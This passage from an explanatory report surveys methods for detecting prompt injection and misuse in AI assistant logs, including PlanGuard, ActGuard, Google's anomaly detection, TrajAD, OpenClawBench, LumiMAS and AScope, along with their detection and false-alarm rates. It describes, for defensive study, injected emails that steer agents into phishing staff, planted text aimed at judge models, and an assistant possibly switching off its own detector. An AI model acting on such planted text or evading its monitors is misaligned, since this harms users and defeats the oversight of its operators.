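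The pattern can also be missing from the log because, in many assistants, the surrounding software searches the memory and adds the results to the model's input without a tool call. With GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 attacks in which the assistant looked up the memory itself, but none of the 57 in which the software supplied the text. Leong points out that any detector that relies only on tool-call logs, including TraceAegis, also misses this pattern, although it might still flag the email for another reason.

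Developers can close this gap by logging the software's own memory searches as events, which existing logging standards allow. This would supply the missing evidence but would not reduce the false alarms, because it would also record the memory searches in harmless sessions.

### Why the order of events isn't enough

The order of events shows which inputs could have influenced an action, but not which ones did. Suppose an assistant reads a calendar invitation, a saved note and the contact list, and then sends a text. Any combination of the three may have affected the text, including none of them, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. After ten reads there are 1,024. The order of the calls rules out none of these, yet whether the session was normal or an attack may depend on whether the phone number came from the contact list or a stranger's invitation.

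A log that includes the functions' inputs and outputs helps identify the source. If the number that received the text appears in the invitation and nowhere else, the invitation is almost certainly the source. Matching text this way works well for addresses and account numbers, which the assistant has to copy exactly, but less well for a document that the model has summarised or translated. It doesn't work for an instruction such as "do this without asking", which can change what the assistant does without any of its words appearing in a later call.

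Another approach is to assume that everything the assistant has read may have influenced everything it does afterwards. Agent-Warden makes a similar assumption about programs and files when it passes its marks along. The assumption is reasonable for a language model, which processes all the text together. But one page from an unfamiliar website would then make every later action in the session suspect, and looking things up on the web is among the most common uses of assistants.

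A perfect record of what influenced each action would remove much of this uncertainty, but some legitimate sessions would still look like attacks. For example, when a user asks the assistant to email the restaurant whose website is open, the email address comes from an outside web page, just as it might in a prompt injection.

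## Does it help to compare the actions with the user's request?

Comparing an assistant's actions with the user's request helps detect misuse caused by something other than the user, such as a planted instruction or the assistant's own mistake, but not misuse by the user. In tests, detectors that read the user's request find most attacks and faults, but they also flag at least several percent of sessions with neither, which is far too many for a large service.

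### Two requests, one trace

A profile answers the question "is this unusual?" The comparison answers a different one, "does this follow from what the user asked for?" Suppose two people's assistants make exactly the same three tool calls, with the same arguments:

| Tool call | Request: "Send my accountant this year's receipts" | Request: "How much have I spent on taxis this year?" |
|---|---|---|
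| `read_files`, this year's receipts | Needed | Needed |
| `read_contacts`, the accountant | Needed | Not needed |
| `send_message`, the receipts to the accountant | Needed | Not authorised |

A detector that has only the actions must give both sessions the same score, even if it checks the files and the recipient. Comparing the actions with the requests clearly shows that the assistant sent the second user's receipts without permission, and which call sent them. A hidden line in one of the receipts may have caused this, or the assistant may have guessed that the user was doing a tax return, but the comparison works in either case.

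Comparing actions with the request also works without a history of the user's activity. On the assistant's first day, a user can ask it to write to an accountant they have never contacted without causing an alert, because the message matches the request.

### Working out what a request allows

Most requests leave out the steps, so a detector has to work out which actions a request covers. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways. All three check calls before they run, but a detector could make the same comparisons on a saved log.

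*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the list of available functions. It never receives the web pages or messages that the assistant reads, so planted text can't change the plan. PlanGuard then compares each of the assistant's calls with the plan and blocks any call to a function that isn't in it. If the function is in the plan but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless formatting or a change of purpose. For the question about taxis, the plan would presumably contain only the file search, and PlanGuard would block the search for the accountant.

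The planner's weakness is that it has to choose the functions before anything has been read, and a request like "Deal with my landlord's email" could require almost any function, depending on what the email says. An assistant that tries another method after an error might also call a function that the plan left out.

*ActGuard* (2026) updates its expectations at each step of the session by having the assistant's model list the functions that could plausibly come next. If the next call isn't on the list, ActGuard searches what the assistant has read for passages that favour the unexpected function over the most likely expected one. If the call is on the list, ActGuard searches for passages that match its arguments, because an attacker may keep a reasonable function and change only an argument, such as the address. A verifier then examines the user's request, the call, the history and those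 passages. If it confirms that a passage is malicious, ActGuard hides the passage and has the assistant choose its action again.

This should work better for the landlord's email than a fixed plan. But the model that lists the expected functions may already have read the planted text, which could then influence both the list and the action.

*AgentTracer* (2026) turns the request into a list of steps, each with a main operation and a permitted target. For the accountant example, the steps might be "read this year's receipts" and "send them to the accountant". Requests state goals but leave out details, so AgentTracer fills the gaps from a store of knowledge about operations and limits each target to what the step needs. An investigator could check the list quickly, but it is still a guess about what the user meant, and a wrong guess would cause a false alarm or missed misuse.

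### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection examines sessions from their logs. It covers business assistants that customers build with Google's development kit and run on its platform. In September 2026 it was in private preview, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

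1. **Statistical screening.** Fast statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation in plain language.
3. **Analysis of single calls.** The system examines individual tool calls and how their arguments changed during the conversation.

The analysis runs separately from the assistant, so it doesn't slow the assistant down, but it can't stop a call that has already run. Each finding has a severity level and recommended actions. The categories of findings include prompt injection, abuse of privileges, and malfunctions such as endless loops and excessive use of computing power.

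In one example that Pogorelec reports, a user asks an inventory assistant to show 100 items at a time. The assistant then calls its `list_inventory` function repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The log contains no errors and no clear breach of policy, but the repetition is unusual enough for statistical screening to find.

The request isn't enough to decide this case, though. Someone who asks for 100 items at a time may want to look at one page or get all the pages in manageable pieces. A warehouse manager doing a stock count and a competitor copying the catalogue could type the same words. To distinguish them, the language model would need information about who the user was and what that person was allowed to see.

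Screening lowers the cost of running the language model, but the model never reads the misuse that screening fails to flag. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million sessions a day with 10 cases of misuse, screening flags 2% of the legitimate sessions and 60% of the misuse. The language model then reads about 20,000 legitimate sessions and 6 cases of misuse. If it recognises 90% of those cases, the overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Recognising all 6 would raise the rate only to 60%.

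The main benefit is that the false-alarm rates multiply too. For half of the final alerts to be real, the language model could wrongly confirm at most about 5 of the 20,000 legitimate sessions, or one in 3,700. That rate is hard to achieve, but much easier than the roughly one in 100,000 that a single detector would need.

An operator would learn more about what the screening misses by staging misuse than by sending the language model a random sample of unflagged sessions. In this example, a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of only 0.04 cases of misuse. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any layer.

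### When the request itself is the problem

Google also offers a separate check that runs before each tool call. It denies calls that break a company's written rules or deviate from what the user intended, according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*. *Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026) reports an example that uses both systems.

A customer orders a $29 docking station and a $120 software licence, then asks a support assistant to refund the licence. A rule written in plain English forbids refunds over $30 for opened digital goods, so a check against that rule denies the refund. The customer then tries to get around the rule by splitting the refund into eight requests for $20 each. Each request passes because it is under the limit, but together they come to $160, more than the $149 order, and an anomaly detector flags the running total. An administrator can then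 add a new rule without changing the assistant.

Comparing these refunds with the requests would have found nothing wrong, since the assistant did exactly what the customer asked. The comparison would also miss a thief using an unlocked phone, or an employee who has a coding assistant copy the customer list. In those cases a detector needs the owner's rules or a profile of the owner's habits. Google designed the refund example as a demonstration, so it shows how the two checks fit together rather than how often they work.

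### Making faulty traces from good ones

To train a detector to compare actions with requests, researchers need examples of sessions that go wrong. Real examples are scarce, and someone has to find the faulty step in each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, avoided both problems by introducing faults into good traces.

They began with 37,625 traces of successful tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical work. A language model removed those with unsound reasoning, which left 34,436. The next steps produced the faulty versions:

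1. Choose a step, usually in the middle of the trace.
2. Put a fault there, such as a wrong argument, a pointless detour, or a signal that the task is finished, which the assistant then ignores.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the session as if the fault had really happened.
4. Record the position of the fault, which is already known.

This worked for 31,742 traces. Pairing each with its original gave 63,484 examples, half of them faulty. People checked 500 examples and agreed with the labelled type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its labelled position in 94.5%.

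Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on these examples. The model receives the task instruction with the trace, so it can judge whether each step serves the task. They scored it mainly by F1, which combines precision *p* and detection rate *d* in one number:

F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*)

F1 is high only if precision and detection rate are both high. A detector that flags every session has a perfect detection rate, but its precision and F1 are poor unless most sessions are faulty.

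| Model | F1, averaged over faulty and normal traces | Faults located and described correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same 4-billion-parameter model, untrained | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The second column matters to an investigator, who would otherwise have to read the whole session to understand an alert. In early tests, models scored about 71.5% when they only had to give the number of the faulty step, apparently because they could often guess it. Liu and colleagues therefore also required the model to reproduce enough of the faulty content.

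TrajAD also worked on unfamiliar kinds of task. When Liu and colleagues left all the simulated physical tasks out of the training data, F1 on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, though correct location fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

There are two reasons to expect worse results on real logs. First, a language model wrote the end of every faulty trace, so TrajAD may have learned to recognise that model's style as well as the faults. The test with unfamiliar tasks doesn't rule this out if the same model wrote those endings. Second, the faults are mostly mistakes and wasted effort, and none of the categories is an attack. Continuing after the task is finished does come close to an assistant doing more than the user asked.

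### Unreliable work in 31,264 traces

A second study with the same lead author used faults that arose by themselves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, collected 31,264 traces from the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw, running six different models on tasks from a standard test of tool use. A language model labelled the traces as normal or as one of five types of anomaly:

- The assistant carries on after signs that a task is beyond its abilities.
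- It changes something before resolving an important ambiguity.
- It commits itself on weak evidence.
- It writes something outside its own workspace before checking enough.
- It ignores errors and moves on to riskier actions.

Success was no guarantee of sound work. Of the 31,135 traces that passed the task's own test, 9.3% still had an anomaly label.

The comparison of detectors used 2,646 traces, of which 391, or 14.8%, had an anomaly label. The false-alarm rates here follow from the published precision and detection rates:

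| Detector | Traces flagged | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters, untrained | 49.8% | 81% | 24% | 44% | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for this task | 41.6% | 81% | 29% | 35% | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the labelled traces | 18.2% | 81% | 66% | 7% | 0.729 |

All three found the same share of the anomalies. Training improved Gemma only by removing about 840 false alarms in this test. Without training, a model asked to look for anomalies will apparently flag them in almost half of all sessions.

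The untrained models did poorly partly because nobody had told them precisely what to look for. On 300 human-labelled traces, adding the labelling guide to the instructions raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.303 to 0.704 for MiniMax-M3. A company that can't train its own detector could therefore gain a lot by giving an existing model better definitions.

The automatic labels agreed with the human ones on 280 of the 300 traces (93.3%), but this is weak evidence that they are accurate. Only 25 of the 300 traces were anomalous, so calling every trace normal would have produced 91.7% agreement. Liu and colleagues also used the test traces to choose the training schedule, which may have made the trained detector's score too high.

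OpenClawBench contains unreliable work rather than misuse, so the F1 of 0.729 isn't evidence that the detector would notice a prompt injection. Its second category would include texting the wrong Ana, which is misuse in the broad sense, but a session where the assistant carefully follows a planted instruction might fit none of the five categories. The result does show that a fairly small model can learn a particular definition of trouble from labelled traces and apply it better than a larger model without that training. The detector also did almost as well on sessions from an assistant model that was missing from its training data. Its F1 on GPT-OSS 20B's sessions was 0.767 without training traces from that model and 0.793 with them. That is encouraging for developers who replace their assistant's model, though all the tasks came from the same test.

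### Performance, meaning, or both

A detector might be able to use some of the meaning without a large language model. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors for systems in which several assistants work together. The first uses performance measures, such as how long each assistant ran, how many tools it called and how much text its model processed. The second converts the text the models write into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The third combines the two.

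Each detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximation of it. Solomon and colleagues trained the networks only on normal sessions, so the networks rebuild normal sessions well. A large difference between the input and the rebuilt version raises an alert. For each application, the researchers recorded more than 2,000 normal sessions and tested the detectors on 200 other sessions, half of which contained a failure.

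They also had GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, judge each assistant's input and output. In this table, the detection rate comes first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Attack | Performance | Meaning | Both | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious text in the user's prompt | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% | 90% / 49% |
| Instructions planted in a web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% | 97% / 87% |
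| False content in stored documents | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% | 89% / 30% |

Performance measures worked best on the web-page attack because the planted instructions sent the assistant from one deceptive link to the next, which took time and extra calls. An injection that changes only one recipient would barely affect these measures. The false content changed what the assistants wrote rather than how long they worked, so the meaning of the text was more useful for detecting it. Adding performance measures to the text-based detector for this attack made it worse than chance, since it flagged a larger share of normal sessions than of attacks.

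The combined detector had the best average across all the failures in the study, which also included invented facts and biased answers, but its average false-alarm rate was still 27%. A language model that reviewed the alerts removed about 60% of the false ones, which would leave roughly one in ten normal sessions still flagged.

Speed is the strongest argument for these detectors. The combined version took 0.057 seconds on average to decide, while the fastest method based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. However, even the detector that uses meaning compares a session with other sessions, not with the user's request. It can detect that the assistants wrote something strange, but a polite email with the receipts attached may not look strange. Solomon and colleagues also found that replacing a tool required retraining the detectors, but rewording a task usually didn't.

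### Linking messages to system events

These detectors all rely on the assistant's own record, which may omit what its programs did afterwards. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines that record with operating system events and compares the result with the user's request.

AScope builds a graph that links assistants, programs, files and internet addresses. Each link is a recorded event, such as one assistant instructing another or a program reading a file. AScope matches the two kinds of record by time and by the names they share, so it can trace a message to its consequences.

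In Cai and colleagues' example, an outside email contains a hidden instruction. One assistant reads the email and has a second fetch employees' addresses from a staff database. A third then sends those employees phishing emails. Looking up staff and writing to them are both ordinary office tasks, so a reviewer has to trace the complete path to see that an outside email started them.

A busy computer produces far too many paths for a language model to read, so AScope ranks them first. It gives each event a score:

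event score = sensitivity of the data × weight of the operation × destination factor

The destination factor is 1 for a trusted destination and 1 + *β* for any other. Suppose a list of addresses has a sensitivity of 5, reading has a weight of 1, sending has a weight of 2, and *β* is 1. Reading the list scores 5, and sending it to an unknown address scores 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. A path's score is the sum of its events' scores, each multiplied by *γ* once for every unit of time between that event and the last one. If *γ* is 0.9 per minute, the reading adds 4.5 to the path's score when the last event comes a minute later, but less than 0.01 when it comes an hour later. An attacker who can make the assistant wait could lower a path's rank, unless the operator sets *γ* to 1.

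The highest-ranked paths go to a language model, which checks whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, whether a program gained rights it should not have, and whether the path fits the request. For the last check, AScope lists permitted goals, resources and limits from the user's first message and the assistant's stated plan. The plan could be a weak point if the assistant writes it after reading planted text.

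Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten staged attacks with system events. It identified 55 of the 72 malicious points and wrongly marked 2 others, for an F1 of 85.3%. It recovered 13 of the 23 whole paths and reported 3 false ones, for an F1 of 66.7%. The graph made a large difference, since the same language model scored only 21.9% on the malicious points when it read the raw logs without the graph. All ten scenarios contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often AScope would flag ordinary work when there is no attack.

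A second test used 645 traces from AgentDojo, a collection of assistant tasks with planted instructions. The test had no system events. It compared the method with AlignmentCheck, a simpler check of whether the assistant's actions still serve the user's goal. Both used the same language model.

| Detector | Successful attacks flagged, of 288 | Other traces flagged, of 357 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AScope | 284 | 81 |
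| AlignmentCheck | 284 | 35 |

Without system events, AScope, the more elaborate method, found exactly as many attacks as AlignmentCheck but raised more than twice as many false alarms, flagging 22.7% of the 357 other traces compared with 9.8%. Those traces came from a test with planted instructions that failed to achieve their aim, and an operator might want to know about a failed attack. Neither rate necessarily applies to sessions with no attack in them.

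Even AlignmentCheck's detection rate is only about 10 times its false-alarm rate. If these rates held where one session in 100,000 was misuse, about one alert in 10,000 would be correct.

### Vague requests and misleading text

People often give an assistant a goal without saying which actions they want it to take. "Sort out my inbox" could cover deleting newsletters, answering a colleague and cancelling a subscription. If a judge compares the actions with the request strictly, it will flag many that the user would have welcomed, while a lenient judge will accept almost anything that involves email. The assistant could ask what the user meant, but people use these products partly to avoid such questions.

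Some sessions have no fresh request to compare with. If an assistant checks prices overnight, the detector has to find the instruction that set up the task, which may be weeks old, and decide whether it still applies. In other sessions, the user tells the assistant to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. When a user says "follow the steps in Sam's document", the steps are legitimate up to a point, but the user hasn't specified that point. Legitimate steps may include installing a program, but not emailing Sam the user's passwords.

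The judging model can also be misled, because an attacker can plant text aimed at the judge as well as the assistant. For example, a web page might include a claim that the user has already approved a payment. PlanGuard protects the plan well by isolating its planner, but its final check on arguments also reads the assistant's reasoning, which the page may have influenced.

An operator could show the judge only the request and the tool calls. This would remove most of the planted text, though some could remain in the calls' arguments, such as the body of an email. It would also remove evidence that an action was innocent. For example, if a user asks the assistant to write to the restaurant shown on the screen, the judge needs the web page to confirm that the address belongs to the restaurant.

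Cheaper judging models still carry this risk. One example is Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of free text and costs little enough to run on every action. In *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, Karo and ToxSec recommend using it to spot suspicious calls and decide which ones people should review. But they warn that it can be confidently wrong and that attackers have good reason to manipulate its inputs, so it shouldn't decide what an assistant is allowed to do.

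Larger models still need a lot of computing time. AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to process a scenario with about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model, and almost all of that time was spent running the model. At 52 seconds each, a million sessions a day would require about 600 copies of the system running around the clock. Processing only the 2% of sessions flagged by a screening step would reduce this to 12 copies, but any misuse the screening missed would go undetected.

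### Who gets to read the requests?

A program can compare actions with requests only if it is allowed to read the requests. Google's system requires logs that contain both the prompts and the responses, and its scanning accounts need permission to read them. Salesforce designed its detector never to read what customers write. The detector can detect that an assistant read far more records than usual, but it would give the two sessions with the accountant the same score. Google's system can tell them apart, provided that its customers store every conversation.

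Some misuse can be detected from commands, without access to the conversation. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes another service, which raises an alert when, for example, a command searches an assistant's container for cloud passwords and keys.

Stored requests are more sensitive on a personal device than in most business software. People may ask an assistant about an illness, a debt or a divorce, and the responses can quote their private files. A log of all this would be valuable to a thief and could become a target for the misuse it is meant to detect. Checks that compare weeks of activity would also require the operator to keep the log for weeks. Cai and colleagues advise companies to collect as little as possible, restrict access to the logs and keep people involved in responding to alerts.

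Collecting more text doesn't always help, either. Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence, for instance if they omit approvals.

A compromise would be to keep a summary of what the request allows and delete the request itself. In the accountant example, the summary "send this year's receipts to the accountant" would be enough to judge all three calls. This would keep the surrounding conversation private, although a summary such as "book an appointment with the oncologist" would still reveal a good deal. Nobody could check the summary's accuracy after the original request was deleted.

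The detector could also run on the user's own device, where the request and the actions may already be. Only the alert would have to leave the device, or nothing if the user responds to it there. The detectors in these studies are small enough to make this plausible. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, TrajAD's 4 billion parameters would take about 2 gigabytes and OpenClawBench's 12 billion about 6. The smaller one might fit on a recent phone and the larger one on many laptops, though compression could reduce their accuracy. LumiMAS is lighter still, and Solomon and colleagues trained it in 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor.

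An assistant that can run commands under the user's account might be able to switch off a detector on the same device or change its records, so the detector would need protection from the assistant. The detector would also have no other users' sessions to compare with, so an attack on thousands of people could appear on each device as a single odd event.

For cloud assistants such as Dots and Muse, moving the detector to the phone would mean sending the records there. OpenAI and Meta already process the requests to carry them out, so they could run a detector without sharing the text with another company. But the detector would give them a reason to keep the text longer.
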